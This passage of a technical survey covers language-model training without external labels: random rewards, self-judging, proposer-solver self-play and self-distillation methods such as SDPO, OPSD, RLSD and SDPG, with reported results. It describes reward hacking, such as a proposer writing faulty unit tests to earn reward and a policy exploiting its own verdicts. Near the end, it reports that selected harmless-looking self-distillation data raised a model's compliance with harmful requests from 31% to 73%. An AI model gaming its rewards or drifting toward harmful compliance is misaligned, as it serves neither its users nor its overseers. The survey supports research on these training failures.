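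One such habit was writing Python code to work through problems, though the model couldn't run the code. The model did this in 65% of its answers before training and in over 90% afterwards, and answers with code were right much more often. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4% without training. When the team removed clipping, random rewards no longer produced a consistent gain.

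Random rewards rarely helped Llama or OLMo models, which lacked this useful habit. They also helped the Qwen model much less on AIME 2025, whose problems came out after the model's training data was collected. On that test, rewards other than correct answers changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, argue that the model had mostly memorized MATH-500, because it could often complete the problems from their opening words but could complete none from a newer test. They trained instead on newly generated arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps. Correct rewards, which gave partial credit for close answers, produced steady improvement. Random rewards produced no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined performance.

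Wu and colleagues also found that the original model did much better without the chat formatting used in training. Training only raised its MATH-500 score to the level it had already reached without that formatting, so much of the apparent gain came from adapting to the format.

Memorization may not be the whole explanation. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) report gains from random rewards in Llama models and in QwQ, a Qwen reasoning model. They calculate that the clipping effect is too small to teach the model anything useful by itself. Clipping makes the policy more decisive, but they found that this alone doesn't guarantee better answers. They also cite experiments by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards didn't consistently improve performance and sometimes hurt it. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open, partly because the studies used different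 prompts, clipping rules and models.

The prompt may matter even when the reward contains no information. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a math problem. The paper's explanation is that a prompt can bring out a useful behavior the model already has, which some random updates then reinforce.

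These results weaken the case for majority voting on Qwen models. In Shao and colleagues' comparison, majority voting beat random rewards by only 5.7 points, and rewarding majority answers known to be wrong worked nearly as well as rewarding majority answers in general. When they repeated test-time reinforcement learning on other models, it often produced no gain. But Zuo and colleagues reported a gain of 15.1 points on MATH-500 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model that random rewards didn't help in Shao and colleagues' experiments. Votes may therefore be informative for some models, but showing this requires a comparison with random rewards on the same model, preferably on problems it could not have seen.

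The main experiments by He and colleagues also used a Qwen model, and Wu and colleagues found signs that Qwen3 models had also memorized tests. Memorization could explain part of the early rise in accuracy under voting, but it doesn't explain why accuracy later fell while the model's answers agreed with each other more and more.

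## Letting the model judge its own answers and set its own tasks

Voting and confidence rewards use little of an answer's content. A model can instead read its own answer and grade it, as a separate judge would. This works even on essays and proofs, whose wording varies too much for a vote. The judge changes along with the policy because they are the same model.

### Training on its own grades

The best-known early test came from Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They wanted to replace the frozen reward model with one that could improve during training. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 grading examples. Each grading example gave a short justification and a score out of 5, and the team kept only examples whose scores agreed with human rankings. They then ran two rounds of this loop:

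1. A fixed chat model wrote new prompts.
2. The model in training wrote four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model graded each answer three times, and the team averaged the grades.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers became a preference pair, unless their scores were equal.
5. The team trained the model on these pairs with DPO.

| Stage | Wins against GPT-4 Turbo | Pairs ranked as people ranked them | Relative answer length |
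|---|---|---|---|
| Human answers only | – | 65.1% | – |
| Human answers and grading examples | 9.9% | 78.7% | 1.0 |
| After one self-judged round | 15.4% | 80.4% | 1.4 |
| After two self-judged rounds | 20.4% | 81.7% | 2.3 |

The model became a better judge in both rounds without new grading examples. But the two rounds together raised its agreement with people by only 3.0 points, compared with 13.6 from the original grading examples.

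GPT-4 picked the winners, and language-model judges often favor long answers, so the extra length may explain part of the gain. In a blind comparison on 50 prompts, the researchers also preferred the later models. The model improved most at tasks such as writing and role-play, but its accuracy on GSM8K's grade-school math problems fell from 60.3% to 57.7% over the two rounds. The loop also relied on an outside model, Claude 2, to compare saved versions of the model and decide when to stop each training run.

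*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) repeated the method with the smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct and controlled for answer length. Over four rounds, the model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 22.9% to 26.9%, 30.4%, 34.9% and 35.5%, so the fourth round added only 0.6 points. Answers grew by only about 6%, so length can't account for the improvement. In the paper's own method, the model also judges its own judgments and is trained on pairs of better and worse ones. This raised the win rate after four rounds to 39.4%.

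### What a self-judge has to get right

A model that grades an answer by solving the problem again will often repeat its mistake. If it computes 7 × 8 as 54 both times, it will mark 54 as correct. Self-judging therefore works best when the model is better at judging answers than at producing them, which is most likely on tasks where checking is easier than solving.

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) measured how well a model judges its own work. Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, was given 100 model-written solutions to logic puzzles, half of them correct. The model accepted 26 of the 50 correct solutions and 21 of the 50 wrong ones.

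Suppose a developer randomly pairs solutions the model accepted with solutions it rejected. Only the accepted solution is right in 30% of pairs, and only the rejected one is right in 20%. In the other half, both are right or both are wrong, so the pair contains no information about correctness. After one round of training on its own verdicts, the model accepted 31 right solutions and 9 wrong ones. Only the accepted solution would then be right in 53% of pairs, and only the rejected one in 7%.

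Training made the model better at judging solutions as well as at producing them. These puzzles came from the training set, so the improvement may be smaller on new ones. The 1-billion-parameter Gemma model initially accepted 16 right solutions and 15 wrong ones, so its judgments carried almost no information. After training, it improved only slightly, accepting 18 right solutions and 11 wrong ones.

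### Self-made labels against true labels

Qi and colleagues studied how closely a model given only problems, without their answers, could match the results of training with true answers. They used knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver must work out who is which. If Ann says "Bob is a knave" and Bob says "We are both knights", then Ann must be a knight and Bob a knave. Each extra person doubles the number of possible combinations, so a puzzle with eight people has 256.

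The team trained the models on puzzles with two or three people and tested them on puzzles with two to eight. For each training puzzle, the model wrote eight solutions and judged each one 16 times. In the main setting, a solution was labeled right if the model approved it in at least 60% of its judgments and wrong if it did so in at most 40%. The team discarded the rest and used DPO to train the model on pairs of solutions labeled right and wrong.

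In another version, the model wrote a critique of its solution and then revised it, for up to four rounds. Each revision that changed the verdict from "wrong" to "right" provided a training pair. The table shows average test accuracy after one round of training. The self-judged column gives the best result among four thresholds, which biases it slightly upward.

| Gemma 3 model | Before training | Self-judged | Self-judged, with revision | True labels |
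|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 7.8% | 8.4% | 7.8% | 12.5% |
| 4 billion | 31.0% | 40.7% | 42.2% | 46.6% |
| 12 billion | 47.5% | 51.1% | 52.8% | 53.6% |

With revision, the 12-billion-parameter model got 87% of the gain that true labels gave, the 4-billion-parameter model got 72%, and the smallest got none of it. In a sample of 100 solutions by the 4-billion-parameter model, one revision corrected 27 wrong solutions and spoiled 12 right ones. In the smallest model, corrections and new errors nearly canceled out.

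Size alone doesn't explain these results. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, from a different model family, rose from 17.3% to only 19.4% with either kind of self-judging, but to 30.6% with true labels.

### The plateau

The gains shrank with each round. Three self-judged rounds on the same puzzles raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score from 31.0% to 40.7%, then 43.3%, then 44.1%. It did slightly better, at 44.8%, when the second round used harder puzzles with four or five people. With true labels in both the first round and this harder second round, it reached 53.3%.

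The gap between self-made and true labels was therefore 5.9 points after one stage and 8.5 after two. This makes the 12-billion-parameter model's near tie less conclusive, because that comparison covered only one round on the easiest puzzles. True labels might have produced better results there too after a second stage.

Qi and colleagues also mixed the two sources of labels:

| Labels for 2–3 people | Labels for 4–5 people | Average test accuracy |
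|---|---|---|
| Self-made | Self-made | 44.8% |
| True | Self-made | 48.0% |
| Self-made | True | 53.3% |
| True | True | 53.3% |

On the easy puzzles, training on the model's own labels prepared it for the next stage as well as training on true labels did. On the harder puzzles, true labels led to scores 5 to 8 points higher. At least for these puzzles, the results support using the model's own labels first and saving scarce true labels for harder problems. Qi and colleagues, however, suggest that a developer with few human labels might start with them and switch to self-judging later.

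Self-judging mostly made the model more reliable on puzzles it could already solve. Over three rounds, its single-attempt accuracy rose by 13 percentage points, but the share of puzzles it solved at least once in 32 attempts rose only from 78.0% to 78.8%. Voting rewards similarly make a model more likely to give answers it already favored.

### Beyond puzzles

The gains were much smaller on ordinary mathematics. The team trained the 4-billion-parameter model on its own verdicts about problems from OpenThoughts3, a public collection that includes proofs and science questions. Its score on MATH-500 rose from 75.8% to 77.4%, and its score on TabMWP, a test of word problems with tables, rose from 84.5% to 87.4%. Its GSM8K score didn't improve. Doubling the training data from 20,000 pairs to 40,000 brought little further gain and lowered the scores on TabMWP and the logic puzzles.

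Many of these problems had no answer that a program could check, so the team couldn't measure what true labels would have achieved. They suspect that the model couldn't distinguish plausible but flawed reasoning from sound reasoning. With the grading prompt used for this experiment, it correctly judged 81% of a sample of MATH solutions, but a judge that approved every solution would have scored about 76% if the share of correct solutions was the same as on MATH-500.

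### An easier checking task

He and colleagues, whose voting runs collapsed, got sustained improvement when the model checked its own answers to the number puzzle Countdown. The player combines three or four given numbers into an expression that equals a target. For example, 4, 7 and 25 can make 93 as 25 × 4 − 7. With four numbers there are up to 7,680 ways to arrange the numbers, operations and brackets, but checking a proposed expression takes only three operations.

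The team trained two base models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, on 4,000 such problems. Each model attempted a problem and then answered a separate prompt asking whether its solution was correct, and its verdict served as the reward. Both models did much better than copies trained on a confidence reward. Around step 200, the verdicts became less accurate as the policy began to exploit them, but their accuracy recovered and stayed above 50%. The share of truly correct solutions rose throughout.

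The instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B did better still, starting above 60% and ending above 80%. It succeeded with both grading prompts the team tried, while the base model of the same size succeeded with only one.

The difficulty of checking probably explains much of the difference from Qi and colleagues' results. A knights-and-knaves answer is also simple to check in principle, by comparing each statement with the identity the answer gives its speaker. But their grading prompt asked the model to check the whole chain of deduction, including whether it covered every case. On a sample of 60 puzzles, the much larger Gemma 3 27B judged 68% of solutions correctly with this prompt and 90% with a general one. The 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose only from 53% to 60%. Better instructions might have narrowed the gap to true labels, though probably not closed it for small models.

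The experiments differed in other ways too. The models in He and colleagues' experiment judged new answers at every step, while Qi and colleagues fixed each round's labels before training on them. The Countdown models also didn't have to progress from easy problems to harder ones. A short program can check Countdown answers perfectly, so the task doesn't need a self-judge. The result is most relevant to tasks that a model can check easily but a program can't, and the experiment didn't include any.

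### Preferring its own work

Language models tend to rate their own writing too highly, which is called self-preference. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, who built pairs of answers of equal quality so that any consistent preference had to be bias. More capable models didn't tend to show less self-preference, and sometimes they showed more. Having the judge score several aspects of an answer separately reduced the bias by about 31.5% on average.

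If a model judging answers gives a fixed bonus to everything it wrote itself, the bonus cancels out in GRPO when all the answers in a group come from that model. When the group also contains answers from people or other models, the bonus makes training favor the model's own answers over better ones.

According to Tech Times, a model judges text partly by how probable it finds that text, and its own writing is highly probable by construction. This likely cause of self-preference is a problem even when the model judges only its own answers. The model would give the largest bonus to its most typical answers and the smallest to its unusual ones, including any that are unusually good.

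*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), a theoretical paper, uses the extreme case, in which the self-reward is the answer's log-probability under the current model. This rewards confidence, so the paper offers little evidence about whether a model can find faults by reading its answers.

Using a different model as the judge doesn't always remove the bias. If a model related to the judge wrote some of the policy's training data, the judge may give higher scores to answers in its own family's style, a problem known as preference leakage.

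### Writing the problems as well

A model that judges its own answers still needs problems to solve. In proposer-solver training, the same model writes the problems, as the proposer, and attempts each one several times, as the solver. The proposer earns a reward when a problem is neither trivial nor impossible for the solver, since the solver learns nothing from problems at either extreme.

Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Questioning Language Models*, started from a single prompt that named a topic, such as word problems with linear equations. Both roles shared the same weights. For mathematics, the solver's reward was 1 if its answer matched the most common one. If m of the N answers matched it, the proposer's reward was

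1 if 1 < m < N, and 0 otherwise

With eight answers, the proposer was therefore rewarded for a problem if between two and seven of them agreed. In arithmetic, it began with problems such as 563 + 247 − 189 and by step 20 was writing problems such as 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111. R-Zero, a similar system that He and colleagues describe, gives the proposer the highest reward when about half the solver's answers agree, and penalizes repeated problems.

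A solver's answers may disagree because the question is ambiguous rather than hard. If a train leaves at 3 o'clock and arrives at 5, the journey may have taken 2 hours or 14, and the proposer earns a reward if the solver gives both answers. Because voting rewards the most common answer, the solver also earns a reward when that answer is wrong.

For programming, Chen and colleagues had the proposer write five unit tests with each problem. The solver's reward was the share of tests it passed, and the proposer earned 1 if the solver passed some but not all. Running the tests removes the need for a vote, but the proposer's errors can still make the reward wrong. If one of the five tests expects the wrong output, a correct program passes only four, so the solver earns 0.8 and the proposer earns 1. If all five tests were correct, the same program would pass them all and the proposer would earn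 0. A proposer facing a strong solver therefore earns more by writing a faulty test.

The table shows test accuracy for two Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion parameters, one for mathematics and one for code. In the control, the solver's reward depended only on the format of its answers.

| Training | Three-digit multiplication | Linear equations | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 44.0% | 32.0% |
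| Self-play, format reward only | 82.6% | 55.3% | – |
| Self-play | 94.8% | 60.0% | 39.1% |

In multiplication, most of the gain depended on the votes. In algebra, the format reward alone produced 11.3 of the 16 points, and the remaining 4.7 points amount to about five questions on a 100-question test. Qwen2.5 models in particular sometimes improve with random rewards, so the format-only control is needed to interpret the result.

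Absolute Zero, which Qi and colleagues used as a comparison, gets its answers by running code. The proposer might write a short program and an input, then ask the solver to predict the output. Running the program confirms that the task is valid and supplies the right answer, so a wrong answer gets no reward even if it is common. The training needs no human-written problems, but it is limited to tasks that a program can check.

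Qi and colleagues compared two released Absolute Zero models with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had gone through ordinary post-training, and with the same Qwen model after self-judging on OpenThoughts3 problems.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Hardest MATH problems | TabMWP | Knights and knaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 90.2% | 73.5% | 49.7% | 91.9% | 18.1% |
| The same, after self-judging | 90.6% | 76.0% | 51.5% | 92.3% | 17.6% |
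| Absolute Zero | 84.0% | 74.4% | 32.8% | 68.8% | 5.1% |
| Absolute Zero, coding version | 83.4% | 72.6% | 40.1% | 78.5% | 8.5% |

The Absolute Zero models roughly matched models with ordinary post-training on MATH-500 but scored well below them on the other tests. Practice on self-written coding tasks had therefore not replaced ordinary post-training, even with reliable answers. The comparison of training methods isn't controlled, because Absolute Zero started from base models that had not learned to follow instructions, and the table doesn't show how much it improved them.

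A program can confirm the answer to a task without showing that the task was worth learning. For example, a proposer could keep a solver at a 50% success rate with tedious arithmetic that teaches it little else. CPMobius, another system that He and colleagues describe, instead bases the proposer's reward on changes in the solver's performance. This rewards useful problems more directly, if the developer can measure that performance reliably.

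## The model as its own teacher, given feedback on its attempt

A model that grades its own answer usually has no more information than it had when it wrote the answer. Running a program adds information, such as an error message, but GRPO reduces the result to a pass or a fail. In self-distillation with feedback, the same model is given the message and then re-scores the tokens of its attempt.

### Re-scoring a failed program

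Suppose a model has to write a function that averages a list of numbers. Its program divides the total by the number of items, so it crashes on an empty list with the message "ZeroDivisionError: division by zero". The trainer then puts this message in the prompt and has the same model recompute the probability of every token in the original program, without writing a new one.

Most tokens keep about the same probability. The largest changes come at the point where the program should have checked for an empty list:

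| Possible next token | Probability without the message | Probability with the message | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| "return", which starts the division | 0.80 | 0.20 | −1.39 |
| "if", which starts a check | 0.10 | 0.75 | +2.01 |

The advantage is the log of the second probability minus the log of the first. Training makes "return" less likely at this point and "if" more likely, even though the model never wrote the check.

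*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) calls this method Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). In one example, Qwen3-8B wrote a function that returned the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback was "Don't include n." With that feedback in the prompt, the model's probabilities changed mainly at the tokens that set the end of the range.

The self-teacher is the model with the feedback in its prompt, and the student is the same model without it. The advantage formula is the same as in distillation from a stronger model, but the self-teacher differs from the student only in having more information.

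### The loss and the advantage

SDPO minimizes

loss = sum over the answer's tokens of KL(student's next-token distribution ‖ self-teacher's next-token distribution)

The trainer treats the self-teacher's probabilities as fixed numbers when it computes the gradient. Otherwise, the model could also lower the loss by learning to ignore the feedback.

GRPO and SDPO can use the same policy-gradient code with different advantages:

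GRPO: reward − mean reward of the group

SDPO: log P(token | question, feedback, earlier tokens) − log P(token | question, earlier tokens)

Hübotter and colleagues left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Unlike GRPO, SDPO gives a separate advantage to each likely next token at each position. To save memory, they treated only the student's 100 most likely tokens individually and grouped the rest. Re-scoring takes one extra pass over each answer, which is much faster than generating it.

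If eight programs all fail, GRPO gets no training signal from them, but SDPO can still train on their eight error messages. The messages help even without token-level detail. When the team averaged SDPO's advantages into a single number per answer, it still beat GRPO, though a separate advantage for each token worked better.

SDPO was tested on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 contest programming problems. Qwen3-8B started at 27.9% and reached 41.2% with GRPO and 48.8% with SDPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final accuracy after generating a quarter as many answers. Both methods trained on these same problems, with half of the unit tests held back, so the scores don't measure performance on new problems.

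### When there is no error message

Many tasks return only a pass or a fail. For these tasks, SDPO puts a successful attempt from the same group in the self-teacher's prompt as a correct solution, and the self-teacher re-scores the failed attempts with that solution in view. A checker still has to identify the successful attempt, and if there isn't one, the self-teacher's prompt contains no extra information.

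Hübotter and colleagues tested this on science questions and tool use with Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B-Instruct. Within five hours of training, SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%. Most of this gain came from chemistry with the Olmo model, where SDPO reached 80.0% and GRPO 56.7%. GRPO did better in three of the ten combinations of model and task. SDPO's answers were on average less than a third as long as GRPO's.

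Error messages and successful attempts work best together. After 60 training steps on the programming problems, accuracy was 39.9% with only the program's output as feedback, 42.6% with only successful attempts, and 48.3% with both. Adding the failed attempt to the self-teacher's prompt as well lowered accuracy to 44.5%. A model shown its earlier program tended to write one that failed in the same way.

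Using the model's own successes can make its answers less varied, because a randomly chosen success usually follows the model's most common approach. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a review of self-distillation for mathematics, describes an experiment by Nicolicioiu and colleagues on Qwen3-8B. Self-distillation raised accuracy on one attempt from 71.9% to 73.4%, but the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 83.6% to 78.5%.

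### A slowly changing self-teacher

If the self-teacher always has the student's latest weights, a bad update damages both. Hübotter and colleagues therefore made the self-teacher a moving average of the student. After each update, its weights move about 1% of the way toward the student's. They also tried a mixture of the original and current models as the self-teacher.

| Self-teacher's weights | Best accuracy in the first 90 steps |
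|---|---|
| Always the same as the student's | 36.1% |
| Frozen at the start | 48.8% |
| Moving average of the student's | 49.3% |
| Mixture of original and current | 50.6% |

Training with the first self-teacher eventually diverged. The frozen self-teacher did nearly as well as the two that changed slowly, so most of the gain didn't require the self-teacher to improve. The student also became more accurate than the original self-teacher, even though that self-teacher had access to the feedback.

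### Learning before the first success

SDPO can also train a model on a single hard problem before the model has found any solution. Hübotter and colleagues chose nine LiveCodeBench problems on which Qwen3-8B had less than a 3% chance of succeeding even once in 64 attempts. The model made 16 attempts at a time, and SDPO used the feedback to update its weights after each batch.

SDPO reached a 22% chance of finding a solution in about a third as many attempts as either independent sampling or keeping past feedback in a long prompt. After 2,750 attempts, SDPO had found a solution in 53.2% of cases, compared with 41.5% for independent sampling and 35.6% for the long prompt. It also solved, after 321 attempts, one problem that neither alternative solved. These results cover only nine problems, and the team had excluded any that no method could solve.

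On most of the hard problems in this experiment, the self-teacher never wrote a correct answer after reading the feedback once. It could still improve the student, because recognizing part of a mistake is easier than writing a complete solution.

This ability depends on the size of the model. SDPO beat GRPO by a lot with Qwen3-8B but only a little with Qwen3-0.6B, and it did worse than GRPO with Qwen2.5-1.5B. Adding the two methods' advantage estimates together helped Qwen3-0.6B but slightly hurt Qwen3-8B. A small model may misread an error message, and SDPO then trains it on the misreading.

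### Showing the self-teacher a reference solution

Within days of SDPO, Zhao and colleagues introduced on-policy self-distillation (OPSD), a variant that gives the self-teacher a worked solution from the dataset. According to Robert and Qader, OPSD matched or beat GRPO on mathematics with one answer of at most 1,024 tokens per problem, where GRPO used eight of up to 16,000 tokens each. But with equal generation budgets, an OPSD update took about twice as long as a GRPO update.

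The weakness of OPSD is that the self-teacher's choices can depend on information the student will never have. Suppose a geometry problem has two good solutions, one using coordinates and one using similar triangles, and the reference is equally likely to be either. Given one solution in its prompt, the self-teacher assigns that method's opening token a probability of 90% and the other's 10%. The student has no information about which solution the self-teacher was given, so its best policy is 50% for each. The forward KL divergence between them is then 0.37 whichever solution the self-teacher was given, and the student can't reduce it by getting better at mathematics.

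*Self-Distilled RLVR* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) proved that this leftover loss equals the mutual information between the reference solution and the next token, which measures how much one reveals about the other. Updates that push the student toward different solutions cancel out on average. But a training set usually has only one reference solution per problem, so the student can lower the loss further by memorizing which solution goes with which problem. A stronger teacher that sees only the question doesn't create this leftover loss.

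They trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a model that reads images as well as text, with OPSD. Its accuracy peaked within 10 to 20 steps and then fell, while its answers referred more and more often to a solution that wasn't in the prompt. In one answer, the model wrote that "the reference solution says 'No', which contradicts my calculation". Training on only the most likely token at each position, whether the student's or the self-teacher's, didn't stop these references.

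Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, found a less visible form of the same problem. They had a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model answer 100 math problems with different amounts of help, and counted how often it used words such as "wait" and "maybe".

| In the prompt | Accuracy | Average length | Expressions of doubt |
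|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 30% | 13,054 tokens | 182.5 |
| Solution without its reasoning | 78% | 12,036 tokens | 159.8 |
| Full solution | 98% | 1,873 tokens | 8.8 |

A model needs to test alternatives when it works alone, but not when it can see the solution. Fine-tuning the model on 800 correct answers written without help lowered its AIME 2024 score slightly, from 54.8% to 51.0%. Fine-tuning it instead on 800 correct answers written with the full solution in view lowered the score to 20.2%. Those answers were also much shorter than the unaided ones, so the model may have lost useful reasoning steps as well as useful expressions of uncertainty.

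SDPO with full solutions in the prompt lowered the same model's AIME 2024 accuracy by about 40%, while GRPO raised it slightly. Accuracy fell less when the team removed the reasoning from the solutions. In chemistry, however, SDPO had shortened answers and improved accuracy. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to the range of tasks. A model can do well without searching for alternatives when test questions resemble the training questions, but mathematics tests often require something new.

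Robert and Qader propose that information shown to the self-teacher helps if the student could work it out for itself when answering. By this rule, the division error is useful because a model can learn to anticipate empty lists, but a bare final answer is not. They describe an experiment by Kara and Ersoy in which a critique that corrected only the faulty steps of the student's answer beat a reference solution by 5.27 points, although a separate critic model wrote the critiques. No experiment has yet compared all the main kinds of information under the same conditions.

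### Letting the checker set the direction

Yang and colleagues keep the self-teacher but don't let it decide whether a token becomes more or less likely. In their method, RLSD, the checker determines the direction of every update and the self-teacher adjusts only its size:

token's advantage = A × (1 − λ + λ × w)

A is the answer's ordinary GRPO advantage, and λ sets how much the self-teacher counts. For a right answer, w is the self-teacher's probability for the token divided by the student's, and for a wrong answer it is the inverse of that ratio. RLSD limits w to between 0.8 and 1.2, so the advantage keeps its sign.

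In an example with λ = 0.5, the student gives one token a probability of 0.5 and another 0.4, while the self-teacher gives them 0.6 and 0.2. If the answer is right and has an advantage of +1.73, the first token gets +1.90 and the second +1.56. If it is wrong and has an advantage of −0.58, they get −0.53 and −0.64. The first token, which the self-teacher rates as more likely than the student does, gets more of the credit for a right answer and less of the blame for a wrong one.

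The self-teacher in RLSD sees only the final answer, while OPSD used worked solutions by a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model. The table gives average scores on five tests that combine images and reasoning.

| Training for Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | Average |
|---|---|
| None | 51.5% |
| OPSD | 52.5% |
| SDPO | 52.7% |
| GRPO and OPSD added together | 52.9% |
| GRPO | 53.9% |
| RLSD | 56.2% |

RLSD's lead over GRPO is surprising because the two methods differed so little in this experiment. λ started at 0.5 and fell to zero over the first 50 of 200 steps, so the self-teacher never changed a token's advantage by more than 10%, and the last 150 steps were ordinary GRPO. Repeated training runs are needed to confirm the lead.

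### Adding self-distillation back to the reward

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Policy Gradient*, let the self-teacher influence the direction again, but only on answers that the checker favors. Their method, SDPG, minimizes three terms:

loss = reward loss + β × self-distillation loss on answers with a positive advantage + α × KL penalty

The reward loss uses the same advantages as GRPO. The weight β rises for 50 steps and then falls to zero by step 400, when training ends. The student therefore relies most on the self-teacher, which has access to the answer, early in training and gradually less after that.

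The team trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems. These are the scores at the last step, using the better of two versions of the penalty:

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 28.0% | 24.2% | 71.4% |
| RLSD | 37.8% | 30.0% | 81.3% |
| SDPG | 38.0% | 32.7% | 85.8% |

RLSD accounts for most of the improvement over GRPO. But by step 250 its entropy had fallen almost to zero, meaning it had nearly stopped varying its answers. SDPG's entropy stayed much higher. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, which ended at step 200, RLSD kept more entropy than GRPO.

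Sabbaghi and colleagues' advantage-weighted distillation also beat OPSD when used with a self-teacher. However, unlike SDPO, neither RLSD nor SDPG learns anything from a group in which every attempt fails.

### Longer training and independent tests

Short experiments can miss failures in self-distillation. *When Should the Teacher Move?* (2026) studied self-teachers that copy the student's weights at fixed intervals. A single copy made while the student was getting worse could cause a permanent loss of ability that shorter runs didn't reveal. Keeping the self-teacher frozen between updates made training more stable. According to Robert and Qader, these collapses came after several hundred steps, and the self-teacher in that study had no extra information.

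Researchers still disagree about how quickly to update the self-teacher. Kim and colleagues found that a frozen self-teacher worked better in mathematics than one that was updated, but in the original SDPO experiments, slow updates worked slightly better. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) notes that a frozen self-teacher is stable but becomes outdated, while one that changes quickly can copy the student's errors and reinforce them. Long chains of reasoning in the self-teacher's prompt helped with tool use but hurt mathematics and science, especially when the self-teacher changed quickly.

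Results on forgetting also conflict. Hübotter and colleagues' model averaged 43.5% on four unrelated tests before training on the programming problems, 42.4% after training with SDPO, and 41.8% after training with GRPO. But in *Denser ≠ Better*, models trained on several tasks in turn with SDPO learned quickly and then collapsed, as Robert and Qader report, while those trained with GRPO retained more of their earlier abilities.

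*More Methods, Better Agents?* (Zhong, Fang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest independent test so far. It compared ten self-distillation methods with GRPO on four kinds of agent task, using Qwen3.5 models with 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters. The 132 training runs took 12,124 GPU-hours. Each method beat GRPO in some settings, but only two had a higher average than GRPO's 49.7. PCSD, which adds a distillation loss to GRPO, averaged 54.3, and AgentOPSD, which adjusts token advantages, averaged 51.3.

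RLSD, which the team had to adapt for agents, was among the eight methods below GRPO. With the 4-billion-parameter model, it had the highest score of any method on household tasks, but on science experiments it scored 22.4 against GRPO's 32.2. The comparison didn't include SDPO or SDPG and used only one training run for each method and setting. Zhong and colleagues also found that training could be unstable even when final scores were high.

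Nearly all of this evidence comes from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. At a larger scale, the coding-tool company Cursor used a related method to train Composer 2.5. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 was built on the open weights of Kimi 2.5. When the model made a bad tool call, for example, Cursor inserted a short hint at that point and used the model with the hint as the teacher. Cursor used ordinary rewards alongside this method, so Composer's performance doesn't show how much the hints contributed.

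### Unintended changes in behavior

Self-distillation can teach a model more than the feedback was meant to teach. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) repeatedly trained models on their own safe responses to 20 harmful requests. The self-teacher's prompt contained an unrelated remark, such as "I like Owls", and each updated model became the next self-teacher.

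On-policy training raised Qwen3 14B's compliance with harmful requests on a separate safety test from 31% to 73%. A simulated user who praised the model's refusals also raised compliance, to as much as 55%. The problem was worse in larger models. Randomly chosen harmless training requests didn't cause it, but harmless requests that the researchers selected to cause it did. Reading the feedback and training answers for harmful content would therefore not have caught the problem, so a developer would also have to test the model's safety during training.

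### The supervision that remains

Self-distillation removes the need for a stronger teacher to score the tokens, but the extra information has to come from somewhere:

| Method | What the self-teacher reads | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| SDPO, programming | Error messages and successful attempts | Running the program on tests |
| SDPO, science questions | Successful attempts | An answer key |
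| OPSD, in the RLSD experiments | A worked solution | A much larger model |
| RLSD | The final answer | An answer key |
| SDPG | The final answer and a worked solution | An answer key and Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Composer 2.5 | A short hint about one action | Cursor's training system |

Unlike a fixed set of reference solutions, a compiler or simulator can keep producing new feedback as the policy changes, because it responds to whatever the policy writes.

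Self-distillation also passes on errors in the feedback. If a unit test checks for the wrong output, its error message can lead the self-teacher to lower the probability of correct code. SDPO can also use a judge's written comments, and if the judge asks for more detail in every answer, the self-teacher will raise the probability of tokens that add detail, whether or not the reader needs it. Feedback on open-ended writing would often have to come from a judge, and Hübotter and colleagues left this kind of writing to future work.
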